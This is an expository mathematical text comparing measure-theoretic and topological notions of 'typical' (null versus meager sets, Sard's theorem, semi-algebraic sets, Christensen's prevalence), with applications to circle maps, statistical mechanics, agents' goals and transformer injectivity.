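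As W increases, the rotation number changes continuously, never decreases, and never stays at an irrational value over an interval. If it is the same at both ends of any interval of W, the whole interval is locked. Otherwise there is a fraction strictly between the two end values, and its locked interval lies inside the original interval. So the values of W with a rational rotation number contain an open dense set, and those with an irrational rotation number are nowhere dense.

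Measure gives nearly the opposite answer when K is small. In *Small denominators. I. Mapping the circle onto itself* (1961), Arnol'd proved that the values of W with irrational rotation numbers have positive measure for small K, and that their share tends to 1 as K tends to 0. According to *Endpoints of rotation intervals for maps of the circle*, the measure is positive for every K below 1. For K = 0.1, the locked intervals for 0 and 1/2 have lengths of about 0.032 and 0.0008, and the rest add very little in total, so a W chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 has about a 97% chance of giving an irrational rotation number.

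A physicist who chooses W at random in this way should therefore expect an irrational rotation number, although the topologically typical one is rational. No measurement of W could confirm that the number is irrational, because any margin of error includes locked values. But for small K, most locked intervals are extremely short and belong to long cycles, which an experiment of limited length could hardly distinguish from motion that never repeats.

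The 97% also depends on the distribution of W. If W is instead uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, with K = 0.1, it always lies in the locked interval for rotation number 0. At K = 1 the two notions agree, because the values of W with irrational rotation numbers have measure zero, as Świątek proved.

The two notions give different answers even when the rotation number is irrational. The map is then an ordinary rotation in suitable coordinates. Arnol'd proved that the change of coordinates is smooth for a set of parameter values of positive measure. But *On Non-KAM Invariant Circles for Area-Preserving Twist Maps* (2025) shows that for a comeager subset of the parameter values it covers, the change of coordinates is singular, which means it takes a set of full length to a set of length zero.

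### Does the Markus–Meyer theorem apply to gases?

If typical Hamiltonians are not ergodic, then Boltzmann's explanation seems to fail for typical gases. Frigg and Werndl quote a description of the Markus–Meyer theorem as "the main no-go theorem" for the ergodic approach, and argue that this description is wrong.

Frigg and Werndl start by weakening the explanation's requirement from ergodicity to epsilon-ergodicity. A system is epsilon-ergodic if it is ergodic on its energy surface except for a region of very small volume ε. Such a system will probably approach equilibrium and stay close to it, and they argue that no statistical theory can establish more than high probability. They give the same answer to the objection that the exceptional starting states, though they have measure zero, might be large in the sense of category.

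Weakening ergodicity to epsilon-ergodicity doesn't avoid the Markus–Meyer theorem, since its proof also shows that typical Hamiltonians are not epsilon-ergodic. Frigg and Werndl therefore question the theorem's relevance. It assumes a compact space of states, whereas nearly all systems in classical mechanics have a non-compact one. The energy surface of a gas is usually compact, but the theorem doesn't apply to a single energy surface because its proof varies the energy.

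Their other reply concerns Markus and Meyer's definition of an ergodic Hamiltonian, which requires ergodic motion arbitrarily close to every possible energy. A system that fails only near its minimum energy is therefore disqualified. At such low energies, a real substance is a solid or a glass, or classical mechanics no longer describes it. The theorem has no consequences for the higher energies at which the substance is a gas. Markus and Meyer also showed that the theorem becomes false if a Hamiltonian only has to be epsilon-ergodic at energies that are dense in some range. This reply is strong because it shows that the conclusion depends on a requirement that isn't needed to explain how gases behave.

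Frigg and Werndl also deny that the KAM theorem rules out ergodic gases. For systems with two degrees of freedom, they cite estimates that Arnol'd's proof works only for perturbations below 10⁻³³³ and Moser's only for those below 10⁻⁴⁸, in suitable units. The permitted perturbation shrinks rapidly towards zero as the number of particles grows. Molecules in a real gas repel each other strongly at short range, so the gas is not a small perturbation of one with no interactions.

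The positive case for epsilon-ergodicity is weaker. Mathematicians have proved that hard spheres, which bounce off each other like billiard balls, are ergodic on a torus, but their repulsion is sudden and infinite, so they are not among Markus and Meyer's smooth systems. For more realistic forces, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. The exceptional region also has to be small compared with the set of states from which the gas starts, or at least take up little of that set. If 100 molecules start in the left half of the box, that set has about 10⁻³⁰ of the energy surface's volume, so showing that ε is below one in a million would not be enough. Simulations that sample the whole energy surface could easily miss an exceptional region that small.

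Frigg and Werndl also doubt that being typical matters, because the question is whether the gases physicists actually study are epsilon-ergodic. Bessa and Lopes Dias acknowledge in *Generic Hamiltonian dynamical systems* that generic cases give only limited information about a specific system.

### Justifying a typicality measure

Many physicists explain the approach to equilibrium by saying that typical starting states lead to it, where "typical" means all states except a set of zero or very small volume. An obvious objection is that what counts as typical then depends on the measure, so the choice of volume needs a justification. In *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013), Werndl tries to provide one.

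Werndl first rejects an argument by Itamar Pitowsky, who starts from finite sequences of zeros and ones, counts them equally, and extends the count to infinite sequences. Reading each infinite sequence as a binary number then gives ordinary length on the interval from 0 to 1. Werndl objects that other ways of turning sequences into numbers give other measures, and that the right measure should depend on the dynamics. For example, the logistic map sends x to 4x(1 − x). The interval from 0 to 0.1 has length 0.1, but the points that the map sends into it have a total length of only about 0.051, so length is not invariant under this map. The standard measure for the map, which has density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), gives both sets a measure of about 0.205.

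Invariance isn't enough, since every measure is invariant if nothing moves. Werndl therefore also requires a link to the probability distributions that describe how systems actually start, for example when an experimenter prepares a gas. These distributions may differ between experiments, but Werndl assumes that shifting a region slightly changes its probability only slightly, which is equivalent to having a density. Every open region must also have positive probability under at least one of them. A set is then atypical exactly when it has probability zero under all of these distributions. Werndl concludes that the standard measures qualify as typicality measures, and that any other qualifying measure has the same typical sets. If the system is ergodic, the standard measure is the only one that qualifies. A parallel argument covers the looser sense of "typical" that allows exceptions of small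 positive measure.

The proof wrongly assumes that every set of positive volume contains an open region. A fat Cantor set is topologically small and contains no interval, yet it has positive length. Suppose the only starting distribution is uniform over the gaps in such a set. This distribution has a density and gives every interval positive probability, but it gives the fat Cantor set probability zero. The set is therefore atypical by Werndl's criterion, despite its positive length. The argument works if we instead require that every set of positive volume, not just every open region, has positive probability under some starting distribution.

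With this correction, the assumptions about starting distributions determine which sets are null, and invariance is needed only to fix the sizes of the other sets. The reply to the original objection therefore depends mainly on the claim that starting distributions have densities. Werndl supports this claim with an argument by Malament and Zabell that experimenters lack the precision to prepare a system whose starting distribution has no density, but concedes that our knowledge of these distributions is limited.

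The argument also applies only to starting states. The laws of motion change the state of a gas, so it makes sense to ask whether a measure over states is invariant, but they leave the Hamiltonian fixed, as the circle map does W. To justify a measure over Hamiltonians or values of W, we would need to know how they were chosen.

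## From 1942: why the notions agree in finite-dimensional smooth and algebraic problems

With K fixed, the circle map has only one parameter, W, but measure and category still give different answers because its infinitely many locked intervals are dense. Many claims about goals with finitely many states involve simpler sets, defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Such a set is null exactly when it is nowhere dense.

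### Where a polynomial is zero

Often a property fails only where some polynomial equals zero. For example, a square matrix has an inverse unless its determinant is zero, and the determinant is a polynomial in the matrix's entries. If p is a polynomial in n real variables that is not identically zero, then the set Z of points where p is zero is closed, null and nowhere dense.

Z is closed because p is continuous, which makes p zero at any limit of points in Z. The proof that Z is null is by induction on the number of variables. With one variable, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and a finite set is null. With two variables x and y, we can treat p as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x. At least one coefficient is not the zero polynomial, so the coefficients are all zero together for only finitely many values of x. For any other x, the vertical slice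 of Z at x is finite and has length zero. By Fubini's theorem, the area of Z is the integral of the lengths of its slices, and finitely many exceptional slices don't affect an integral, so the area is zero. If p is xy − x, for example, the slice at x = 0 is a whole line, but every other slice is the single point y = 1.

The step from n − 1 variables to n is the same, except that the slices have n − 1 dimensions and are null by the previous step. Bentkamp wrote a computer-checkable version of this proof in *Theory Lebesgue_Zero_Set*.

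Any closed null set is nowhere dense, because it equals its own closure and cannot contain a non-empty open set, which would have positive volume. Z is closed and null, so it is nowhere dense. The converse is false, since a fat Cantor set is closed and nowhere dense but has positive length. For polynomials, we could also prove that Z is nowhere dense by slicing, using the counterpart of Fubini's theorem for meager sets given in Tel Aviv University's *Fubini's theorem and Kuratowski-Ulam theorem* (2013).

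### Real-analytic functions

A function is real-analytic if, near each point, it equals the sum of a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions, and their ratios wherever the denominator isn't zero. If a real-analytic function on a connected open region isn't zero everywhere, its zeros again form a closed, null and nowhere dense set. The region has to be connected because otherwise a function could be 0 on one interval and 1 on another.

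*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof. Let w be a zero of the function f. Some partial derivative of f must be non-zero at w, since otherwise the power series would make f zero near w and therefore on the whole region. Choose a non-zero derivative of the lowest order, and write it as a first derivative of g, where g is either f or a lower-order derivative of f. Then g is zero at w but has a non-zero slope there, so near w the zeros of g form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space, and such a surface is null. There are only countably many choices of g, and for each one, countably many pieces of surface cover all the zeros of f that lead to that choice. The zeros of f therefore lie in a countable union of null sets, which is null.

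To show that an analytic equation almost never holds, we therefore need only one point where it fails. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, apply this method to transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. They ask whether two different prompts can put a model into exactly the same internal state at the last position of the prompt. If the network's components are analytic, the squared distance between the two states is an analytic function of the model's parameters. For any two prompts, they construct one choice of parameters for which this distance isn't zero, so the parameters that make the two prompts collide form a null set. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the parameters that make at least one pair of them collide also form a null set. Random initialization from a distribution with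 a density avoids this set with probability one. They also prove that the parameters' distribution still has a density after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the usual training method.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds the topological counterpart by showing that the parameters without collisions form an open dense set. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, apply the same lemma to transition probabilities and show that, for any non-constant reward function on the states, almost every environment has a unique optimal policy.

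### Semi-algebraic sets

A semi-algebraic set is a finite union of sets, each defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Examples include a disc and the half-plane of goals with x greater than y.

On the line, a semi-algebraic set is a finite union of points and open intervals. The roots of the nonzero polynomials in its definition divide the line into finitely many open intervals. No polynomial in the definition changes sign within one of these intervals, so each interval is either entirely in the set or entirely outside it. A Cantor set, fat or thin, is therefore not semi-algebraic, and neither is the set of rationals.

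In higher dimensions, we can cut space into finitely many cells so that each cell is either inside the set or outside it. *An Introduction to O-minimal Geometry* (Coste, 1999) describes the method. For the circle x² + y² = 1, we cut the x-axis at −1 and 1. Over the interval between these points, the lower and upper halves of the circle separate three open regions. Repeating this for the other pieces of the axis gives 13 cells in total, of which five are open regions and the rest are points and curves.

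If a semi-algebraic set contains an open cell, it has positive volume and is not meager. Otherwise it is a finite union of cells of lower dimension, each of which is null and nowhere dense. So for these sets, "null", "meager", "nowhere dense" and "of lower dimension" are equivalent. Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis (2015), in *Generic minimizing behavior in semi-algebraic optimization*, state the result for complements, that a semi-algebraic set is dense exactly when it has full measure, and exactly when it is topologically generic. For sets in general, density is much weaker, since the rationals are dense but null.

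Many sets are semi-algebraic even though their usual definitions are more complicated. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the projection of a semi-algebraic set onto fewer coordinates is also semi-algebraic. A definition can therefore use "for some real number x" or "for every real number x" and still describe a semi-algebraic set. For example, the pairs (b, c) for which x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution are those with b² ≥ 4c. But a definition that uses "for some natural number n" may describe a set that isn't semi-algebraic. In Coste's example, the points (x, y) with y = nx for some natural number n form infinitely many lines, so the set isn't semi-algebraic.

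The general setting for this agreement is an o-minimal structure, a collection of sets that includes all solution sets of polynomial equations and is closed under finite unions, complements, products and projections. Its members on the line must be exactly the finite unions of points and intervals. These axioms are enough to produce cells, so here too a set in the structure is null exactly when it is nowhere dense. Alex Wilkie proved that adding the exponential function to the polynomials still gives an o-minimal structure. Exponentials appear, for example, in an agent that chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Coste (2007) notes that o-minimal structures also cover analytic functions on closed and bounded sets. The sine function on the whole line is not allowed, because its zeros are an infinite set of isolated points.

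### Sard's theorem

Sard's theorem covers many smooth problems that are not algebraic. Suppose an agent chooses a number x to maximize yx − x⁴/4 + 3x²/2, where y is a parameter of its goal. At the best choice the derivative is zero, so y = f(x), where f(x) = x³ − 3x. The slope of f is 3x² − 3, which is zero at the critical points x = 1 and x = −1. The values of f at these points, f(1) = −2 and f(−1) = 2, are its critical values, and all other numbers are regular values.

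The equation has three solutions if y is strictly between −2 and 2, and one if y is less than −2 or greater than 2. At any regular value, a small change in y moves each solution slightly and smoothly. At y = 2, two of the three solutions merge, and they disappear if y increases. Ties can still occur at regular values. For example, 0 is a regular value, but at y = 0 the agent is indifferent between √3 and −√3.

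Let f be a map from a region of Rᵐ to Rⁿ, with m at least n. A critical point is a point where the matrix of first derivatives has rank less than n, so that, to first order, changing the input cannot move f(x) in every direction. A critical value is the value of f at a critical point. Sard (1942), in *The Measure of the Critical Values of Differentiable Maps*, proved that the set of critical values is null if f has at least m − n + 1 continuous derivatives. The critical points may fill the whole region. For a constant function, for example, every point is critical, but there is only one critical value.

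The proof is short when m and n are both 1. If f is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, we can cut this interval into N equal pieces so short that the slope of f varies by less than ε on each. If a piece contains a critical point, the slope stays between −ε and ε there, so the values of f on that piece fit into an interval of length ε/N. There are at most N such pieces, so intervals of total length at most ε cover the critical values.

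For functions from the plane to the line, the theorem requires two derivatives, and *An elementary example of Sard's Theorem sharpness* (Ferrera 2022) shows that one is not enough. Ferrera constructs an increasing function h of one variable, with a continuous derivative, whose critical values are exactly the points of the Cantor set. The slope of h(x) + h(y) is zero in both directions exactly when x and y are both critical points of h, so its critical values are the sums of two points of the Cantor set. These sums include every number from 0 to 2. Half of any such number can be written in base three with the digits 0, 1 and 2, and doubling each digit gives 0, 2 or 4. Each of these is a sum of two digits that are 0 or 2, and the numbers from 0 to 1 that can be written with only those digits make up the Cantor set.

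Regular values have full measure under Sard's condition, so they are dense. They are also open if f is defined on a closed and bounded set. The set of critical points is then closed and bounded, so the critical values form a closed null set, which is nowhere dense. The same is true on an unbounded region if the points that f sends to any bounded set of values form a bounded set, as they do for x³ − 3x. Economists use this version to show that typical economies have finitely many equilibria, which vary smoothly with people's resources.

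Without such a condition, the regular values may contain no interval. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, and take a smooth function on the line that is constant at height qₖ near each positive integer x = k. Every rational is then a critical value. The critical values are still both meager and null, because the line is a countable union of closed, bounded intervals and the critical values from each interval form a closed null set. People sometimes call the topological conclusion alone "Sard's theorem", but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sard theorem* notes that it isn't equivalent to the measure-theoretic one, because a closed meager set can have positive measure.

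### Smooth functions with large zero sets

Sard's theorem limits the size of the set of critical values, but not how many points share one critical value, and the zeros of a smooth function can form a fat Cantor set, which is nowhere dense but has positive measure. For each gap in the set, with endpoints a and b, let f(x) = e^(−1/((x − a)(b − x))) inside the gap, and let f be zero on the set. Each derivative of these bumps gets smaller as the gaps shrink, so f has derivatives of every order everywhere, and it is zero only on the fat Cantor set. Mityagin's argument fails for f because every derivative of f is zero at every point of the set.

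So an author who says that a defect occurs only where some smooth function is zero must also show that the function is analytic or has some other property that prevents this kind of flatness. Mityagin notes that the proof also works for some "quasi-analytic" functions, whose derivatives grow at a limited rate.

Drusvyatskiy and colleagues describe a related failure in optimization. They construct a convex function g with a continuous derivative. An agent that chooses x to maximize vx − g(x), where v is a parameter of its goal, has a unique best choice that depends continuously on v. But near every value of v, for any number K, some change in v moves the best choice by more than K times as much. If g is semi-algebraic, this can happen near only finitely many values of v.

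### Dense exceptional sets

A property can be generic in both senses and still fail arbitrarily close to every goal. Suppose a goal consists of two rewards, x and y, and the exceptional goals are those with ax = by for some integers a and b that are not both zero. These goals form countably many lines through the origin, one for each rational slope and one vertical. Their union is null and meager but dense, like the rationals in the real line, so an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any other goal exceptional.

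Infinitely many requirements can create this problem even when each is a simple polynomial condition. Von Strauss's open dense set of parameters, for instance, depends on having finitely many prompts. With infinitely many prompts, the exceptional set could still be a countable union of null, nowhere dense sets, but it might not be closed.

### Near-exceptions

Exact equality rarely matters in practice. If an agent has 20 states with independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that any two rewards are equal is zero. But the probability that some two are within 0.01 of each other is 1 − 0.81²⁰, or about 98.5%. The points close to a set of volume zero can fill most of the space, so an agent that can't distinguish rewards closer than 0.01 will nearly always face what looks like a tie.

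The size of the set of near-exceptions also depends on how we measure nearness. The polynomial x¹⁰ is zero only at x = 0, but it is below 0.001 for about half of the numbers between −1 and 1. A theorem about exact optimality can therefore imply little about agents that are only nearly optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove their result for optimal policies and leave open the case where a policy's performance is only within some δ of the best.

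The language-model results show the same gap. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions, and even the closest states were well separated. Von Strauss also found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with the internal states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels for each number, produced a few collisions. The models' estimated ability to separate the hardest pairs of prompts also fell as the prompts got longer.

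Rounding the parameters themselves changes the problem, because a distribution over finitely many values has no density. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if each variable is drawn uniformly and independently from a finite set of k numbers, a non-zero polynomial of degree d is zero with probability at most d/k (Smith 2024, *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*). For a polynomial of degree 3, the bound is about 19% with 16 possible values, but less than 0.005% with 65,536. Two rewards drawn this way from the whole numbers 0 to 9 are equal with probability exactly 1/10, which is the bound for d = 1 and k = 10, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

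### A practical test

Suppose finitely many real numbers describe each goal, and finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in those numbers determine whether a goal has some property. Then the property holds for almost every goal exactly when it is topologically generic, and in that case it holds on an open dense set. *Metric Regularity. Theory and Applications*, a 2015 survey, accordingly uses "generic" for semi-algebraic problems to mean outside a set of lower dimension.

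If a property fails only where one polynomial is zero, a single goal at which the polynomial is non-zero proves that the property holds both generically and for almost all goals. One example is not enough for a property defined by inequalities, since the goal x = 1, y = 0 satisfies x > y, but only half of the plane does.

Many questions about finite decision processes pass the test. For a fixed discount rate, Harwood and colleagues' formula gives a policy's value as a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the value is linear in the rewards. A randomized policy adds only finitely many parameters, so a condition such as "some policy does better than this one" is also semi-algebraic. The test does not cover conditions that range over infinitely many whole numbers, or goals that need infinitely many parameters.

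## From 1972: "almost every" in infinite-dimensional spaces

Describing a continuous utility function on an interval takes infinitely many parameters. Meager sets are still well defined in the space of these functions under the sup norm, but null sets are defined using volume, which has no counterpart in spaces of functions.

### Why functions have no volume

Adding a fixed vector v to every point of a set in Rⁿ shifts the set without changing its volume. We can also shift a set S of functions by adding a fixed function v to each of them, and we write the result as S + v. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992) explain in *Prevalence* why no useful measure on a function space is unchanged by shifts.

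In the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with the sup norm, the ball of radius 1 around the zero function contains all the functions that stay strictly between −1 and 1. One of these is zero except for a bump of height 1/2 between 1/2 and 1, another has a bump of the same height between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. Any two of these bump functions are 1/2 apart, so the balls of radius 1/4 around them don't overlap, and all of these balls lie inside the ball of radius 1. They are shifted copies of one another, so a shift-invariant measure gives them all the same value. If the large ball has finite measure, that value must be zero, because there are infinitely many small balls inside it. Countably many balls of radius 1/4 cover the whole space, so it then has measure zero too.

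The same argument works for a large ball of any radius, so a shift-invariant measure is either zero everywhere or infinite on every ball. The argument fails in Rⁿ, where a ball of radius 1 can contain at most 4ⁿ disjoint balls of radius 1/4, but it works in every infinite-dimensional separable Banach space. A Banach space is a complete vector space whose distance comes from a norm, and it is separable if it has a countable dense subset.

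A weaker requirement is that shifting a null set always gives another null set. The normal distribution on Rⁿ meets this requirement, but no probability distribution does in infinite dimensions. For example, Wiener measure is the distribution of Brownian motion, a random continuous path that starts at 0. The functions with f(0) = 1 have probability zero under it, but subtracting 1 from each gives all the functions that start at 0, which have probability one.

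### Shy and prevalent sets

In 1972, Christensen got around this by letting the measure vary with the set. A Borel set S (one built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions) is Haar null if some probability distribution gives probability zero to S + v for every v. Any subset of such a set is also Haar null. The name refers to Alfréd Haar, who extended the idea of volume to a large class of groups in 1933 (Elekes and Nagy, 2016, *Haar null and Haar meager sets*).

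Hunt and colleagues rediscovered the idea twenty years later. They called these sets shy, and their complements prevalent. In an addendum, they acknowledged Christensen's work and noted that the two definitions are equivalent in separable spaces. "Almost every function" now usually means every function outside some shy set.

Shy sets keep the main properties of null sets. In Rⁿ, a set is shy exactly when it is null. If S is null, the uniform distribution on a ball gives every shifted copy of S probability zero. For the converse, suppose a distribution μ gives every shifted copy of a Borel set S probability zero, and consider the set of pairs (x, y) with x + y in S, measuring x by μ and y by volume. For each fixed y, the values of x with x + y in S form a shifted copy of S, which has probability zero, so by Fubini's theorem the set of pairs has measure zero. For each fixed x, the values of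 y with x + y in S form a shifted copy of S, which has the same volume as S, so the measure of the set of pairs equals the volume of S. The volume of S is therefore zero.

By definition, shifting a shy set gives another shy set. In a separable space, a shy set also contains no ball, because countably many shifted copies of any ball cover the space, so every distribution gives at least one copy positive probability. Prevalent sets are therefore dense.

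A countable union of shy sets S₁, S₂, S₃, … is also shy. Each set has its own test distribution, and Hunt and colleagues replace these with versions concentrated so close to zero that we can draw one function from each and add them all up. For any Sₙ, the other draws only change which shifted copy of Sₙ the draw from its own distribution would have to land in, so the sum lands in any given shifted copy of Sₙ with probability zero. The distribution of the sum is therefore a test distribution for every Sₙ, and so for their union.

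The requirement that S be a Borel set, or lie inside a shy Borel set, is necessary even on the real line. Elekes and Steprāns (2012), in *Haar null sets and the consistent reflection of non-meagreness*, proved that some subset of the line is not null even though all its shifted copies have probability zero under a single distribution.

### Probes

One can often prove that a property is prevalent by adding a random combination of a few fixed functions to an arbitrary function. A probe for the property is a finite-dimensional space P of functions such that, for every function f, the sum f + p has the property for almost every p in P. "Almost every" has its ordinary meaning here because P is finite-dimensional.

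For example, almost every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a non-zero integral. The constant functions are a probe. If we add a constant c to any continuous function f, the integral increases by c, so it becomes zero only when c is minus the integral of f. If we draw c uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability zero. The set of functions with integral zero is also closed, and therefore Borel, so it is shy.

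This conclusion depends on how we represent goals. Since adding a constant doesn't change any preferences, we could represent each goal by the version with integral zero. Every goal would then belong to the exceptional set. The probe adds random constants, so it can't be used within this representation, where adding any nonzero constant would make the integral nonzero.

A similar method shows that almost every continuous function on the interval reaches its maximum at only one point. Balka, Darji and Elekes, in *Bruckner-Garg-type results with respect to Haar null sets in C[0, 1]* prove the stronger result that almost every continuous function takes different values at all its local maxima and minima. To show that the maximum is unique, we choose two disjoint closed intervals I and J with rational endpoints and add a function that is 0 on I, equals u on J, and is linear in between. The maximum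 on J increases by u and the maximum on I doesn't change, so the two are equal for only one value of u. If a function reached its overall maximum at two points, its maxima on I and J would be equal for some such pair. There are countably many pairs, so the functions that reach their maximum more than once form a shy set.

Some classes of functions that matter in applications are themselves shy. *Measure-theoretic notions of prevalence* (Shi, 1997) shows this for the continuous functions that are monotonic on at least one interval. Let g be a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. If f + sg and f + tg were both monotonic on an interval for two different numbers s and t, both would have a derivative almost everywhere on it, and so would their difference, (s − t)g, which is impossible. So f + tg is monotonic on a given interval for at most one value of t, and again it is enough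 to consider the countably many intervals with rational endpoints. Utility functions for which more is always better therefore form a shy set, and a property of almost every continuous function may fail for all of them. Economists who study such functions use a version of prevalence relative to a convex set.

### Agreement and disagreement with category

Prevalence and category agree in several well-known cases. Stefan Banach proved in 1931 that the continuous functions without a derivative at any point are comeager, and Hunt proved that they are prevalent. No one-dimensional probe can establish prevalence here. If the probe consists of the multiples of a continuous function g, let f(x) = −xg(x). Then f(x) + λg(x) = (λ − x)g(x), which has a derivative at x = λ for every λ between 0 and 1. Hunt therefore used a two-dimensional probe, consisting of all linear combinations of two functions: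 the sum of cos(2ᵏπx)/k² over all positive whole numbers k, and the same sum with sine in place of cosine.

Hassler Whitney's embedding theorem, which concerns smooth maps of a d-dimensional surface into a space of 2d + 1 dimensions, also holds under both notions. For a closed loop, d is 1, and the theorem implies that a typical smooth map into three-dimensional space gives a loop that doesn't cross itself. Whitney proved the theorem for a comeager set of maps, and Hunt and colleagues state it for almost every map, using the linear maps as a probe.

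The 1992 paper's examples of disagreement are finite-dimensional, where "shy" just means "null". One is the map of the complex plane that sends z to e^(2πiα)z + z², which near zero is almost a rotation through a fraction α of a full turn. Carl Ludwig Siegel proved that for every irrational α that is not a Liouville number, and so for almost every α, the map is exactly a rotation near zero in suitable coordinates. But Hubert Cremer had already shown that no such coordinates exist for a comeager set of α.

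Elekes and Steprāns give examples in infinite-dimensional spaces where the two notions disagree. If we count infinite slopes as derivatives, the continuous functions with a derivative somewhere are still meager, but Luděk Zajíček proved that they are no longer shy. Permutations of the integers are a more extreme case. They form a group, and composing with fixed permutations replaces shifting. A topologically typical permutation has infinitely many cycles of every finite length and no infinite cycles, but almost every permutation, in the sense of prevalence, has infinitely many infinite cycles and only finitely many finite ones.

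### Every distribution lives on a shy set

A set K in a Banach space is compact if every sequence in K has a subsequence that converges to a point in K. Closed balls in Rⁿ are compact. In an infinite-dimensional space, compact sets are both nowhere dense and shy.

Compact sets are closed, so K is nowhere dense if it contains no ball. A ball of radius r contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius r/4. The centres of these balls are at least r/2 apart, so no subsequence of them converges, and a compact set can't contain them all.

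To show that K is shy, we look for a direction v such that every line in that direction meets K at most once. If a line in direction v meets K at two points x and y, then v is a multiple of x − y. For each whole number N, the multiples t(x − y) with x and y in K and t between −N and N form a compact set, which is nowhere dense. The directions that fail are therefore a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and by Baire's theorem they don't fill the space. Any other direction gives a one-dimensional probe.

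For continuous functions, compactness amounts to a common bound on their size and on how fast they vary. For example, the functions whose values and slopes all lie between −M and M form a compact set. Every function with a continuous derivative belongs to one of these sets for some whole number M, so the set of functions with continuous derivatives is both meager and shy. The same is true of any family of functions that depend continuously on finitely many real parameters, such as those that a neural network of fixed size can represent.

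Every probability distribution on a separable Banach space is also concentrated on a set of this kind. Shi gives the standard proof. For any ε > 0 and each n, countably many balls of radius 1/n cover the space, so some finite number of them together have probability greater than 1 − ε/2ⁿ. For each n, let Kₙ be the union of the closed versions of these balls, and let K be the intersection of all the Kₙ. K has probability at least 1 − ε, and it is compact because it is closed and finitely many balls of any given radius cover it. The union of the compact sets obtained for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has probability one, but it is shy and meager.

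So for any distribution over functions, some property holds for almost every function but has probability zero. In Rⁿ this is impossible for a distribution with a density. Brownian motion is an example. With probability one, at every time x, its path changes by at most a constant times h^0.4 over a sufficiently short time h. Shi notes from Hunt's work that almost every continuous function breaks this bound at every point, whatever the constant. Galeati and Gubinelli (2020), in *Prevalence of ρ-irregularity and related properties*, warn that a statement about Brownian paths doesn't show whether a property is prevalent.

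If a property is prevalent, there is some random function W such that, for every fixed function f, f + W has the property with probability one. A prevalence theorem therefore supports predictions about a process that adds noise distributed like W, independently of the function it starts with. To apply the theorem to actual goals, we would need evidence that the process producing them adds such noise.

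### Sets that are neither shy nor prevalent

To prove that a set A is not shy, we have to rule out every test distribution. It is enough to show that A contains a shifted copy of every compact set. Suppose A were shy, with test distribution μ. As we have just seen, μ gives some compact set K positive probability. A contains K + v for some v, so K lies inside A − v, which must also have positive probability. But μ gives every shifted copy of A probability zero, so A cannot be shy.

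Shi applies this test to the space of sequences that tend to zero, with the sup norm. Let A be the set of sequences in this space with no negative terms. A is closed, and making one sufficiently late term slightly negative takes any sequence out of A, so A is nowhere dense. But for any compact set K in the space, the space contains a sequence x such that the nth term of every sequence in K lies between −xₙ and xₙ. Adding x to every sequence in K moves K into A, so A is not shy. By symmetry, the set of sequences with no positive terms isn't shy either. It shares only the zero sequence with A, so A is not prevalent.

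Balka and colleagues call a set Haar ambivalent if it is neither shy nor prevalent. The set of functions with a positive integral is an easy example, because both it and its complement contain balls. For the same reason, it is neither meager nor comeager. But Balka and colleagues also found Haar ambivalent sets that are comeager. Andrew Bruckner and Krishna Garg proved that a topologically typical continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 takes its maximum and its minimum at one point each. It takes every value in between on a Cantor set, except for countably many values, which it takes on a Cantor set and one extra isolated point. Balka and colleagues proved that the set of functions that fit this description is Haar ambivalent.

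The order of the quantifiers can also decide whether a set is ambivalent. Let P be a non-empty closed set without isolated points, such as the Cantor set. If P is fixed, the set of continuous functions with slope +∞ at every point of P is shy. If P may depend on the function, the set is ambivalent. This larger set is a union over uncountably many choices of P, so the rule for countable unions doesn't apply.

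Hunt and colleagues tried to give some of these intermediate sets a size. A test distribution with compact support assigns a probability to each shifted copy of a set. The set's lower density is the highest lower bound on these probabilities that we can get by choosing the distribution, and its upper density is the lowest upper bound. If the two densities are equal, their common value is the set's relative prevalence. Every ball has relative prevalence zero, although no ball in a separable space is shy.

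Relative prevalence doesn't help with many of the sets we would like to compare. The set of functions with a positive integral, for example, has no relative prevalence, although symmetry suggests an answer of one half. For any probability distribution with compact support, subtracting a large enough constant from every function in the set gives a set with probability one, and adding a large enough constant gives a set with probability zero. The lower density is therefore 0 and the upper density is 1. A claim that most utility functions have a positive average therefore needs a probability distribution.

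### The failure of Fubini's theorem

In finite dimensions, Fubini's theorem lets us study a set of pairs one slice at a time, in either order. Christensen showed that this fails for shy sets. In his example, we take a square-integrable function f on a circle and a point t on that circle, and ask whether the Fourier series of f, which represents f as a sum of waves, converges at t.

Lennart Carleson proved that the Fourier series of every f converges at almost every t. Yet at any given t, the series diverges for almost every f. The proof uses a function g whose series diverges at t. If the series of f + rg and f + sg both converged at t for different numbers r and s, the series of their difference, (r − s)g, would converge there too. So for each f, the series of f + rg converges at t for at most one r, which means that g spans a one-dimensional probe.

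Suppose that in every environment, almost every utility function makes an agent behave in a certain way. If finitely many numbers describe each utility function and each environment, and the set of pairs that produce the behaviour is Borel, it follows that almost every utility function produces it in almost every environment. If the space of utility functions is infinite-dimensional, this inference is invalid. In Christensen's example, with t as the environment, almost every function has a divergent series in each environment, but each function has one only in a null set of environments.

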